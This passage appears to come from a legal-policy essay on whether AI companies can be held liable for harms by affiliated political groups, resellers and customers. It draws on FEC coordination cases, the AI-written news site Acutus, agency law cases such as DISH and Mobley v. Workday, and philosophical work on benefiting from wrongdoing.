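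In July 2024 the appeals court rejected both arguments. Pillard wrote that the exemption could not cover spending that was "only tangentially related" to an eventual post. Otherwise, a super PAC could exempt its rent and salaries by tweeting occasionally. At the hearing, the FEC's lawyer had offered no limit on the exemption and said, "we are not big on limits." The group had also said publicly that it was free to coordinate with the campaign, so the commissioners could not reasonably require separate allegations about each offline activity before investigating.

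Campaign Legal Center had won, but the ruling only sent the complaint back to the FEC. The commissioners dismissed it again in October 2024, according to the FEC's *District Court issues Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The law lets a complainant sue the alleged wrongdoers directly if the FEC fails to comply with such a ruling. Campaign Legal Center tried to do so, but in January 2025 a district judge held that the FEC had complied. A new appeal was filed in February 2025, according to a note the agency added to its case summary (FEC, 2024). By then more than eight years had passed since the original complaint, and no court had decided whether the spending was illegal.

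### An agency without a quorum

The FEC could not open an investigation at any point in the 2026 midterm campaign because it had too few commissioners. It needs four to approve enforcement, issue advisory opinions or hold meetings, and it lost its quorum in spring 2025 after two members resigned and President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner. Another resignation later left it with two members, as CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported shortly before the election. The staff kept publishing financial reports and flagging excessive contributions.

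The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, roughly a third of which are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The Senate Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees in a party-line vote on 1 December 2026, and the full Senate was expected to confirm them on 7 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). They would join two Democrats on a commission that needs four votes to act, so it could investigate only when all four members agreed. The commission that deadlocked over Correct the Record had the same two-to-two balance.

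### The Wire by Acutus

The AI industry's political groups developed under this weak enforcement. Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of OpenAI, suspects a super PAC of funding the AI-written news site The Wire by Acutus. The site launched in December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, without bylines or named editors. Johnston heard of it in April 2026 from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, who wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen gave the headline in advance and would conduct the interview only in writing. Johnston searched for a Michael Chen connected to the site and found nobody.

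Michael Chen was very probably software. Johnston put all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 69% as wholly AI-written and 28% as partly so, and attributed three articles to humans. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's code supports the result. The code, which any visitor could inspect, included an editor's screen with a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". An AI system also reviewed the drafts. Dealing with its objections typically took 44 seconds from the first to the last, and the site published 42 articles that the system still rated as needing revision.

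The site misled at least some of the people it dealt with. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group of independent journalists. One of the site's articles criticized John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns for AI safety. It named the clients of his unrelated video business and said the site had asked each of them whether they planned to keep working with him.

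Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. Others promoted the interests of drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and Republican candidates for the Senate. Johnston thinks the mix looks like a public-relations firm's client list. If he is right, evidence of who ran the site would not establish who, if anyone, paid for the articles about AI.

### The links to OpenAI

Johnston traces a chain of people and firms from OpenAI's president to the site. *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, in Tom's Hardware, repeats most of that chain. Obsolete, a newsletter whose author is also a critic of OpenAI, collects press reports about how Leading the Future began.

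| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to Leading the Future | He and his wife gave it $25 million | Documented |
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to Leading the Future | He helped to set it up, according to press reports quoted by Obsolete | Documented for the launch; he denies a role in its decisions now |
| Leading the Future to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | The firm's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
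| Targeted Victory to Novus Public Affairs, a public-relations firm | Novus names Targeted Victory as a client on its website | Documented, but the work Novus did is unknown |
| Novus to Acutus | Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, promoted the site, and its articles suited his clients | Inferred |
| Leading the Future's money to Acutus | The links above, and similar arguments about AI regulation | Inferred |

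The evidence linking Novus to the site is circumstantial. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. Hynes also appeared in an article as an expert. In January 2026 the site published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before Trump signed a law to reform them. The drug makers' association PhRMA, a client of Novus, had lobbied for the reform. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but the site's internal records listed "PhRMA statements" among its sources. These facts make it likely that Novus had something to do with the site, but they don't show who paid for the articles on AI. Johnston writes only that OpenAI's super PAC "may be" using the site, and Futurism described the links to OpenAI as "not a smoking gun".

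In a reply quoted by Obsolete, Leading the Future said that it had not known of Acutus before Johnston's article and did not use it. It said that a third-party vendor had apparently used the platform without the group's knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The group thus conceded something Johnston had been unable to prove, that one of its vendors had used Acutus. It did not name the vendor or say what it had hired the vendor to do. The vendor could have been using the site for another client, though it would then be a little odd for Leading the Future to dismiss the vendor.

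OpenAI has denied directing Leading the Future and has said that it has no visibility into the group's operations. A spokesperson also told *Wired* that the company had given no funding or other support to the super PAC or its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI. These denials are about the groups in general, so if true, they cover Acutus too, but Brockman or Lehane could still have known about it as individuals. Lehane told *Wired* that he was not involved in the super PAC's daily operations or decisions and had given it no feedback since its launch.

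Obsolete suggests that the two men could stop the group's tactics. It cites Michael Page, a former lawyer at OpenAI, who wrote that, as he understood it, Lehane could shut the super PAC down in its current form. Page asked people to correct him if he was wrong, and nobody did, but silence on social media is poor evidence. Brockman's remark to *Wired* that his political donations serve OpenAI's mission is better evidence. It makes the gift look less purely personal, though it doesn't show who commissions articles.

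In May 2026 *Wired* reported that marketing agencies acting on behalf of Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Johnston and Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who wrote that story, later connected the nonprofit to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other posed as one of them and posted violent imagery.

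Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reported in August that Acutus was still online but had attracted almost no readers and had published nothing since Johnston's article. Neither Plagiarism Today nor Obsolete mentions a formal complaint or an official finding about the site. So the public has only a critic's suspicions, which the people he suspects deny, and apparently nobody with the power to demand contracts and emails has investigated.

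### Groups on the other side

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* raises similar questions about Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stricter AI regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic. Unlike super PACs, nonprofits of this type don't have to name their donors. Public First Action has passed at least $5.5 million to its three super PACs. Anthropic is its only publicly known donor, but it gave on condition that its money not be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom voters can't identify.

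Anthropic's condition probably has less effect than it appears to, because if the company's money pays for staff, polling and policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on elections. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 directly and under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

The super PAC Leading the Future is more open in this respect, because it discloses its donors and spends on elections itself. But Build American AI does not disclose its donors, and a $100,000 gift that Leading the Future disclosed raises a different problem. The gift came from Perplex AI, which Transformer describes as technically separate from the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity is a government contractor, and the law bars contractors from spending on federal elections.

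DREAM NYC, a New York super PAC, is closer to the cases the FEC's test was written for. It has ties to the campaign of Alex Bores, a House candidate whom Leading the Future opposed. A government accountability group said the ties raised concerns about illegal coordination, which is an accusation rather than a finding. But because a candidate is involved, the FEC could at least ask whether his campaign requested or discussed the super PAC's advertisements.

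### A test for companies and political groups

The FEC could not ask the same question about Acutus's articles on AI, because they were about bills and activists, and nobody has alleged that a candidate was involved in them. Even the articles about Senate candidates would probably be outside the rule, because the site posted them for free on its own pages. The Correct the Record ruling narrowed the internet exemption by excluding costs that have little to do with a post, but the cost of writing an article is not one of those.

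An equivalent test for a company and a political group would have to start with wrongdoing by the group, rather than contact between the two. A candidate may not plan advertisements with a super PAC, but a company may plan a lobbying campaign with a trade association, and companies routinely do. Contact between OpenAI and Leading the Future would therefore matter only if the group had done something wrong, such as deceiving people with an invented reporter or spreading a damaging lie about a critic. The question would then be whether the company had taken part in that.

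Much of the FEC's list of conduct could be adapted for this purpose. An investigator would ask whether the company made a request or approved someone else's idea. She would also ask whether its staff chose the targets, the message or the consultants, and whether they passed on private information, such as which critics worried the company most. If the company and the group shared a consulting firm, she would ask what the firm had learned from each.

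Bailey also lists warning signs for reverse redboxing, including a large first donation from a single source and a super PAC that appears just before its candidate announces. Some of these signs would also apply to AI companies and outside groups. OpenAI's head of global affairs helped Leading the Future at the start, but the group's money came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as well as the Brockmans. Such signs show that a company may have influence, but not that it used that influence to bring about a particular act.

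Such a test would also need a rule for who counts as the company. The FEC's standard of actual authority would exclude everything Brockman does in a personal capacity, which is too generous to a company whose president is paying to influence the laws that govern it. It would be more sensible to presume that senior executives act for the company when they fund politics that directly concerns its business, unless they can show otherwise. The same presumption would apply to Dario Amodei's gift to Public First. This may seem harsh because executives have political rights of their own, but it would attribute only the gift to the company. Holding the company responsible for how the group used the money would require further evidence.

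Redboxing shows that a public message should be judged by whether it would be useful to readers who weren't planning to spend money. AI companies publish their views on legislation, and a group that reads them and campaigns for the same laws has not coordinated with anyone. But if a company published a list of troublesome critics with notes on where to advertise against them, that would be a request, even if anyone could read it.

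The two commissioners in the Correct the Record case wanted evidence about each payment before they would investigate. Outsiders can almost never provide that, especially when the money may have passed through a super PAC, a consulting firm and a public-relations firm. Two standards of proof would be better. Evidence of close general ties should be enough for an investigator to see the contracts, invoices and messages, but the company should be held responsible only if there is evidence about the harmful act itself.

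Under these standards, the public evidence about Acutus would not make OpenAI responsible for the site. It would justify requiring Leading the Future to name the vendor it dismissed and disclose the instructions it gave them. The group may have asked only for favourable coverage, without asking how the vendor would get it. In that case, there was no contact about the fake reporter, and the group would not be responsible under a coordination test. The dismissal would also count in its favour, because a client that knowingly keeps the benefit of such work can become responsible for it. Anyone who still wanted to hold Leading the Future responsible would have to argue that its power over the vendor makes it so.

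## Control: when a contractor counts as an agent

Leading the Future hired the vendor that used Acutus, but says it knew nothing about the site. Under US law, such a client's liability for its vendor depends largely on how much power it had over the vendor's work and what it hired the vendor to do. Both factors also matter for an AI developer and the firms that sell its models.

### Employees, contractors and agents

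An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, a rule lawyers call respondeat superior (Latin for "let the superior answer"). That scope can include acts the employer has forbidden. If a salesman at an AI company lies to a buyer about what a model can do, the company is liable to the buyer even if its handbook forbids lying, because selling is his job. The company isn't liable if he hits a neighbour at the weekend.

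The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm doesn't have to pay when the firm's van hits a cyclist, because the firm chose the driver and the van. Control is the usual dividing line because whoever decides how to do a job is normally in the best position to do it safely. Using control as the test also prevents employers from avoiding liability by calling their staff contractors, whatever their contracts say.

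The contractor rule has exceptions. Some duties are non-delegable, which means a company can pay someone else to perform them but remains liable if the work goes wrong. For instance, a shop has to keep its floor safe for customers even if an outside firm does the cleaning. If a legislature gave AI developers a non-delegable duty to check who their customers are, a developer that left the check to a reseller would still be liable if the reseller skipped it.

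A company can also be liable through apparent authority, when it has led outsiders to reasonably believe that someone acts for it. A developer that lets a reseller use its logo and email addresses runs this risk. A company can also become liable afterwards through ratification, if it learns what someone did on its behalf and accepts the act as its own, for example by keeping a sale it knows a contractor made by fraud.

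A contractor is also an agent if it acts on behalf of another party, the principal, and is subject to the principal's control. Both parties must agree to this arrangement, though they need not call it agency. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) takes these elements from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law that American judges often follow. A right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it, so an agent can be a separate business with its own staff.

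It is difficult to determine how much control is required. Chang cites a federal appeals court that required only a "minimal level of control" to find an agency relationship, but much more intrusive control to find that the agent was an employee. A company can therefore be a firm's principal without having the liability it would have for everything an employee does at work.

### DISH Network and its retailers

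DISH Network, a satellite television provider, sold its service through its own staff and some 50 "order-entry retailers", outside firms that sold by telephone across the United States. A retailer entered each order directly into DISH's computer system. DISH then arranged the installation, collected the customer's payments and paid the retailer a commission.

Four of these firms called people on do-not-call lists, and made other calls in which nobody spoke when the customer picked up. The federal government and four states sued DISH. After a five-week trial, a judge found that DISH and its agents had broken telemarketing rules more than 65 million times, and ordered DISH to pay $280 million.

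In *United States of America v. DISH Network L.L.C.* (2020), the government argued that DISH "caused" the illegal calls by hiring the retailers that made them. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, was sceptical because hiring a contractor causes calls, but not necessarily violations. Some retailers will also break the speed limit or underpay their workers, he reasoned, and it would be strange to blame DISH for that just because it wanted to sell television. He left the meaning of "cause" open and asked instead whether the retailers were DISH's agents.

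The contract stated that the retailers were not DISH's agents. Easterbrook gave this no weight, because parties who have created an agency relationship in substance can't undo it by denying it in a contract. The contract also required retailers to follow all of DISH's "business rules", which could cover any "process or procedure" and which DISH could change at any time, for any reason or none. Easterbrook concluded that DISH had complete control over the retailers' performance. The retailers also had no stock of their own, and acted directly for DISH when they entered orders in its system.

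Under the telemarketing rules, a seller must stop calling anyone who asks it to. Because the retailers were treated as DISH's agents, they and DISH counted as a single seller and had to respect each other's do-not-call lists. Otherwise, a family could have told one retailer after another to stop and still have received calls about DISH from the next.

DISH's main defence was that its contracts required the retailers to obey the law. Easterbrook replied that a principal is liable for what its agents do within the task it has given them, which here was selling DISH's service by phone. The trial judge had also found that DISH knew about the illegal calls, and DISH did not contest that finding on appeal. A principal that learns of its agents' illegal behaviour, does nothing and keeps receiving the gains is liable for it. DISH objected that it had not known about each call. Easterbrook answered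 that an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's, and the retailers certainly knew that they were making millions of calls.

Easterbrook did reverse the trial judge on the amount of the penalty, which the judge had set at $280 million, or about 20% of DISH's annual profits. Easterbrook thought a penalty should normally start from the harm done, not the defendant's wealth, and that a court could then multiply the figure to account for undetected violations. He was not shocked by the total, which came to about $4 a call and was far below the legal maximum of $660 billion. DISH later settled for $210 million, with $126 million going to the federal government and $84 million to the four states, according to the Department of Justice's *DISH Network to Pay $210 Million for Telemarketing Violations*. DISH also agreed not to contest its liability.

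Before settling, DISH asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* describes the retailers as independent firms that hired their own staff, devised their own marketing and in many cases also sold services from DISH's competitors. DISH says that the four offenders lied to it about what they were doing, and that it warned retailers it suspected and eventually dropped those that didn't improve.

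The petition compares the case with *Jones v. Royal Administration Services*, a 2018 decision by another federal appeals court. A company that sold service contracts for cars had hired a telemarketing firm. The company approved the firm's scripts and trained the telemarketers, and its president visited the call centre several times. The judges considered ten factors, such as the skill the work required, who supplied the tools and whether pay was by time or by the job. They decided the company had too little control to be liable as if it were the telemarketers' employer.

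DISH had a fair complaint that Easterbrook relied mainly on one clause to find complete control and didn't go through the factors. But the plaintiff in *Jones* did not argue ratification, so that court did not have to decide what follows when a seller knows about the illegal calls and keeps the customers. The finding that DISH knew about the calls supports the result in its case better than the business rules do. A different appeals court had already upheld a jury verdict against DISH over a retailer's calls, relying on evidence beyond the contract.

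### The limits of the task

DISH hoped to benefit from an earlier decision by the same appeals court, *Bridgeview v. Clark* (2016). Jerry Clark, who ran a small hearing-aid business in Terre Haute, Indiana, told a marketing firm to fax an advertisement to about 100 businesses within 20 miles. The firm sent 4,849 faxes across three states, according to an extract of the opinion published by the law firm Severson. Clark had to pay $500 to each of 32 recipients within the 20 miles, or $16,000 in all, and nothing to anyone farther away, according to the case database Midpage.

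Clark was not liable for the faxes sent outside the Terre Haute area because he had never given the firm the job of sending them, did not know about them, and had no use for customers in Chicago. Their illegality was not the reason, since the faxes to Terre Haute were illegal too. An instruction to send faxes to 100 businesses near Terre Haute defines the contractor's task, but an instruction to obey the law does not narrow it.

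This weakens the legal position of a developer that relies on a clause requiring its resellers to comply with all laws. The developer would be better protected if it had authorized a reseller to sell only to hospitals and the reseller had secretly sold to a debt collector. Even then, the developer would have to explain why it accepted the debt collector's fees.

Scope becomes harder to judge when someone does several kinds of work in the same field. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) describes calls that thousands of voters received two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. An AI-generated voice imitating Joe Biden used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and, prosecutors alleged, suggested that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant,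 admitted that he had arranged the calls.

Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden in that primary. Kramer's job was to get Phillips's name onto the ballot, and he said he had acted alone in making the calls, according to Fortune (2024). The Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had agreed a month earlier to pay $1 million, as reported in WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had told the jurors that he meant the calls as a warning about AI.

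The control test is most relevant to the Phillips campaign, which had paid Kramer and stood to gain if Biden's supporters stayed at home. But the campaign had hired him to get Phillips onto a ballot, and on the public evidence, calling another candidate's voters was outside that task. Apparent authority doesn't make the campaign responsible either, because Kramer had disguised the calls to look as if they came from a prominent local Democrat, so nobody who heard the message could have thought it came from Phillips. The campaign also distanced itself from Kramer rather than ratifying what he did.

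This conclusion would reverse if the campaign had hired Kramer to reduce Biden's vote by telephone, told him to stay within the law and left the method to him. The fake voice would then have been his way of doing the job, and under Easterbrook's reasoning the campaign would have a hard time denying responsibility for it. The same would be true if campaign staff had heard the recording beforehand and let him proceed without objecting. An outsider would have to see the contract and the messages to tell these situations apart, because the calls would sound the same in each.

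Leading the Future's liability also depends on what it hired the vendor to do, which is unknown. If the vendor was hired to get favourable articles and was free to choose how, using a fake reporter could fall within its assignment, even if nobody at the group knew about him. The articles would be outside that assignment if the group had hired it to design leaflets. Dismissing the vendor would not remove the group's liability for something the vendor had authority to do. That liability would extend to OpenAI only if Leading the Future was itself OpenAI's agent.

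### When the AI company is the agent

In these cases, someone wants to hold the principal liable for its agent's actions. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday instead concerns the agent's own liability. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications, and it argues in its defense that those employers choose whom to hire.

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour, which suggests that no human had read it. He sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal laws against hiring discrimination apply to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

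In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She let much of the case go ahead, assuming, as judges do at that stage, that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and did not just apply the employers' criteria mechanically. Lin saw no reason to treat a company differently because it did this with software instead of clerks.

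She also explained that this kind of liability does not extend to companies whose products have no part in deciding whom to reject. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections.

Lin noted that Mobley had not alleged that employers tightly controlled Workday. She counted this in favour of letting him sue Workday, because a claim against a tightly controlled vendor would merely duplicate the claim against the employer. She had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly programmed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about it, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

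Chang tries to reconcile the ruling with the ordinary definition of agency. An employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules, but it can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. Chang argues that these powers amount to a right of control. The power to overrule a rejection looks like control over the decision. But almost everyone who buys a service can end the contract, so that power does little to distinguish agents from other suppliers. Lin's ruling is persuasive because of delegation. An employer that hands over the job of rejecting people has given the vendor part of its own work, however little the employer understands the result.

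The case has grown since then, but no court has found Workday liable. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age-discrimination claim. The order is provisional and had a low standard of proof, and Workday can ask the court to reverse it once both sides have exchanged evidence. Workday denies that it recommends or screens out applicants. It says one of its tools rates how well an applicant's skills match a job, from "strong" to "low", and that employers can turn the tool off.

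On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. She held instead that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Two weeks later, a judge refused Workday permission to appeal immediately on the federal age claims, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports. The evidence has yet to show whether the software discriminates or whether Workday is in fact the employers' agent.

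If Mobley wins, AI vendors will find it harder to say that their customers make all the decisions. But his theory depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes, and it makes a vendor liable for what its own tool does in the customer's place. It would not make a developer liable for a fraud that the customer planned and carried out.

### The reseller and the customer

Suppose the commissioned reseller looks for clients by using the developer's model to call a million households, including many on the do-not-call list, in a human-sounding voice. Clients pay the developer directly, and the developer sends the reseller 20%. The reseller must follow a partner handbook that the developer can rewrite at will.

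These facts are almost the same as those in the DISH case. The reseller has its own staff and office, but so did DISH's retailers. The reseller made the calls to sell the developer's product, which was the task it had accepted. The developer should be liable, and the case against it becomes much stronger if it keeps taking the money after complaints reach its head office.

The answer would probably change if the reseller bought access in bulk, built a product under its own name, set its own prices and took the loss if nobody subscribed. Easterbrook pointed out that the order-entry retailers "were not resellers of any kind". A firm that trades at its own risk mainly works for itself, even if it agrees to some of its supplier's rules.

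Now suppose the reseller's staff follow the rules but sign up the fraudster who impersonates a bank. Although the reseller is the developer's agent for selling, the fraudster is nobody's agent, so the developer is not vicariously liable for the $2 million his victims lost. But if the reseller's account manager discovers what he is doing, the developer may be treated as knowing it too, even if the manager never reports it, and that could matter for a claim of aiding and abetting. A developer that uses resellers therefore has good reason to require them to report what they learn.

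The paying customer, who deals with the developer directly, is further from being the developer's agent than the reseller is, because the developer pays the reseller to do the developer's work, while the customer pays the developer so that he can do his own. He is in the same position as a DISH subscriber, and nobody would hold DISH liable for a burglary that a subscriber planned while watching its channels. The $60,000 the developer made from him is a separate ground for complaint and doesn't make him its agent.

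Who pays whom is only a rough guide to whether someone is an agent. A developer might give a customer free use of a model in return for promoting it to his followers. The customer would then be acting for the developer when he posted the promotion, but not when he used the model for anything else.

### Usage policies, monitoring and cutting off access

Developers have real power over paying customers. They publish usage policies that prohibit fraud and other misuse, and they can check their servers for signs of it and close accounts. A victim's lawyer could argue that this is more control than DISH had over a firm whose calls it couldn't hear.

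A usage policy is weak evidence of control because it mostly consists of prohibitions. It prohibits the customer from impersonating a bank, but it doesn't specify whom to write to, what to offer or when to send the message. The Restatement supports this distinction in a passage that DISH quoted in its petition, which states that setting standards for acceptable service quality does not in itself create a right of control.

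Easterbrook emphasized that DISH could change its rules at any time and for no reason. This power mattered because the retailers were already doing DISH's selling, and DISH could set rules for every step of how they did it. Terms of service for online products commonly give the provider a similar power, but that can't be enough to create an agency, or hundreds of millions of people would be agents of their email providers.

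Monitoring doesn't by itself give a developer a say in a customer's plans, just as a bank doesn't direct a customer's business by watching for suspicious transfers. In *Jones*, even training and visits to the call centre were not enough to make the contractor an agent. What a developer learns by monitoring may create other responsibilities, because it can no longer claim ignorance, but those would arise from its own knowledge and conduct.

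Cutting off access is the strongest of these powers. A developer can stop the fraudster's messages by closing his account, but that power doesn't let it direct what he does. A landlord can evict a tenant who deals in stolen goods, but we don't call the tenant the landlord's agent. The landlord may be at fault for failing to act, and perhaps the developer is too. Any liability would be primary, because it would rest on their own failure.

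A developer might go beyond these powers by sending its own engineers to a large customer, writing the instructions that the customer's AI system follows, choosing which people the system contacts and approving each campaign before it starts. If the developer is also promoting its own business in this way, the customer begins to look like its agent. If the developer acts only for the customer's benefit, it looks more like Workday and may be the customer's agent.

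### Does a control test discourage supervision?

AI companies could repeat an objection that DISH made in its petition. DISH had set standards for its retailers, watched for violations and punished some offenders. It argued that if a court treats such standards as proof of control, sellers have a "perverse incentive" to impose none, because a company that set fewer standards would be less likely to be held liable.

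This is a serious problem, but companies have reasons to keep control. DISH wanted its retailers to quote the right prices and describe its offers correctly, and a seller that gave up that power would soon have angry customers. Keeping the power but not using it would gain the seller nothing, because the right to control counts even when it isn't used.

A company that ignores signs of illegal conduct also risks liability. *Hodgin v. UTC*, a 2018 appeal over home-security telemarketing that DISH cites with approval, concerned a manufacturer that had accepted sales from illegal calls. The court found no ratification because a company must know the material facts, or know enough that a reasonable person would have investigated further. A seller that ignores many complaints can meet the second condition, but one with no system for receiving complaints might not, so ratification only partly answers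 the objection.

A related difficulty is that a company that tests its software for bias may produce the best evidence against itself. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman et al.) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. Such protection makes testing less risky for the company, but it also keeps the results from applicants whom the software may have harmed and rewards companies for sending their tests through the legal department.

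The objection is strongest when an AI developer can choose between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Chang concludes that publishing weights creates no agency relationship between the publisher and an employer that runs the model. If monitoring and closing accounts made paying customers the developer's agents, the developer could escape liability for their actions by publishing the weights and giving up every means of stopping misuse. That is a strong reason not to treat those safeguards as control. Ordinary customers don't work for the developer anyway, so it can monitor them closely without becoming their principal.

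Resellers need a more careful rule because they do work for the developer. When deciding whether a developer controls a reseller, courts could disregard requirements meant to protect outsiders, such as identity checks or a ban on impersonation, but still count the developer's power over prices, sales methods, targets and scripts. A developer could then add safety requirements without increasing its liability. Some developers would no doubt relabel their sales manuals as safety policies, so judges would have to examine what the rules actually require.

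## Benefit: whether profiting from a harm is enough

The developer in the fraud example made $60,000 from a customer it neither employed nor directed. The customer's victims may not care about that distinction. They lost their savings while the developer made money from the same events, and it seems unfair for the developer to keep it. A benefit test would turn that complaint into a rule, but what the company owed under it could vary greatly depending on what the company gained and whether the victims want that gain or everything they lost.

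### Four kinds of benefit

A company may receive a fee for the harmful act itself. Suppose an app charges $10 for each photograph of a real woman that it turns into a nude image without her consent. The app would have no revenue if these wrongs stopped.

More often, harmful and harmless users pay the same flat fee. A subscriber pays $20 a month whether he uses a chatbot to write a birthday speech or a fake letter from a bank. The developer would lose that money if it closed his account, but not if he gave up fraud and kept subscribing.

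A company can also gain indirectly, through growth or data. Someone who makes deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) with a free tool pays nothing, but his requests may help train the next model, and he adds to the user count the company reports to investors.

A company can also gain a political or competitive advantage. Suppose a political group uses invented reporters to defeat a state bill, which saves every AI company $5 million in compliance costs, including one that had campaigned for the bill. A pure benefit test can't be right, because it would make that company as responsible as one that had funded the group.

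Some fees are hard to classify. *Unreal and Unjust* (Gordon-Tapiero, 2025) lists upgrades sold by makers of image, video and voice generators, including longer videos, voice cloning and watermark removal. Honest film-makers buy these too, but a fraudster has a special reason to pay to remove a mark that would expose him. The paid image features of Grok, xAI's chatbot, are similarly hard to classify.

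### What a beneficiary owes

Philosophers who write about benefiting from wrongdoing mostly discuss innocent beneficiaries. Suppose an examiner with a grudge lowers a student's mark, and the $10,000 scholarship she had earned goes to the runner-up, who knows nothing about the lowered mark. The examiner then dies penniless. Does the runner-up owe the student anything?

Daniel Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), argues that people in the runner-up's position can have such a duty. He assumes that anyone who takes morality seriously must condemn the injustice and want its effects put right. The runner-up has the money only because of the injustice, and the student is still worse off because of it. Butt's crucial premise is that a person can't sincerely condemn a wrong while keeping what he gained from it at the victim's expense. So the runner-up should give up his gain to make good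 her loss. The duty is limited to the gain, so he would owe at most $10,000, even if losing the scholarship had kept her from a career.

One objection is that the runner-up did nothing wrong. He didn't ask for the examiner's help, he couldn't have prevented it, and he may have planned his life around the money. Norbert Anwander's *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005) defends a similar view against the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who argued that people in rich countries owe something to the global poor partly because they gain from unjust institutions. Anwander accepts that people who contribute to an injustice have duties to its victims, but he doubts that benefiting creates such duties by itself. On this view, someone who knowingly buys stolen goods does wrong because her money encourages thieves, not because she got a bargain.

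A defender of Butt can reply that having to give something back is not a punishment. If a courier leaves a neighbour's parcel at your door, you have to hand it over, though nobody blames you for having it. This reply works well for the scholarship, because the runner-up has what the student lost, but badly for the locksmith who gets more business after a run of burglaries. He has nothing that belonged to the victims, and it would be absurd to make him hand over his fees.

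In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), Christian Barry and David Wiens propose a way to separate these cases. They argue that benefit alone does not give innocent beneficiaries special duties to the victims. Those duties arise only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. The runner-up sustains the harm by keeping the scholarship, because the student still goes without it, whereas the locksmith's fees don't prolong the harm to burglary victims.

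Their test gives a plausible answer for the developer, though it requires facts the victims may not have. If the fraudster paid his bills out of the stolen savings, the developer holds some of the victims' money, and keeping it leaves them poorer. If he paid from his own wages before he stole anything, the payment's link to their loss is much weaker. Either way, the developer supplied computing in return, so the $60,000 wasn't a windfall like the scholarship.

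None of these arguments justifies making an innocent developer pay the full $2 million. The fees are 3% of that sum and would give each of the four hundred victims $150, against an average loss of $5,000. An innocent company that gives up a gain ends up roughly where it would have been without the fraud. Making it pay the whole loss would leave it $1.94 million worse off because of someone else's decision, and the victims would need a reason other than benefit to demand that.

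### Dance halls and internet providers

US copyright law sometimes makes a beneficiary pay far more than it gained, but only if it also had some control. A defendant is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), a federal appeals decision from the Fourth Circuit, Judge Rushing explained the rule using an old contrast between dance halls and landlords. A dance hall owner who hires a band that plays copyrighted songs without permission is liable, because he controls the premises and the songs bring in paying customers. A landlord whose tenant infringes copyright at home is not liable, because he doesn't supervise the tenant and the rent is the same either way.

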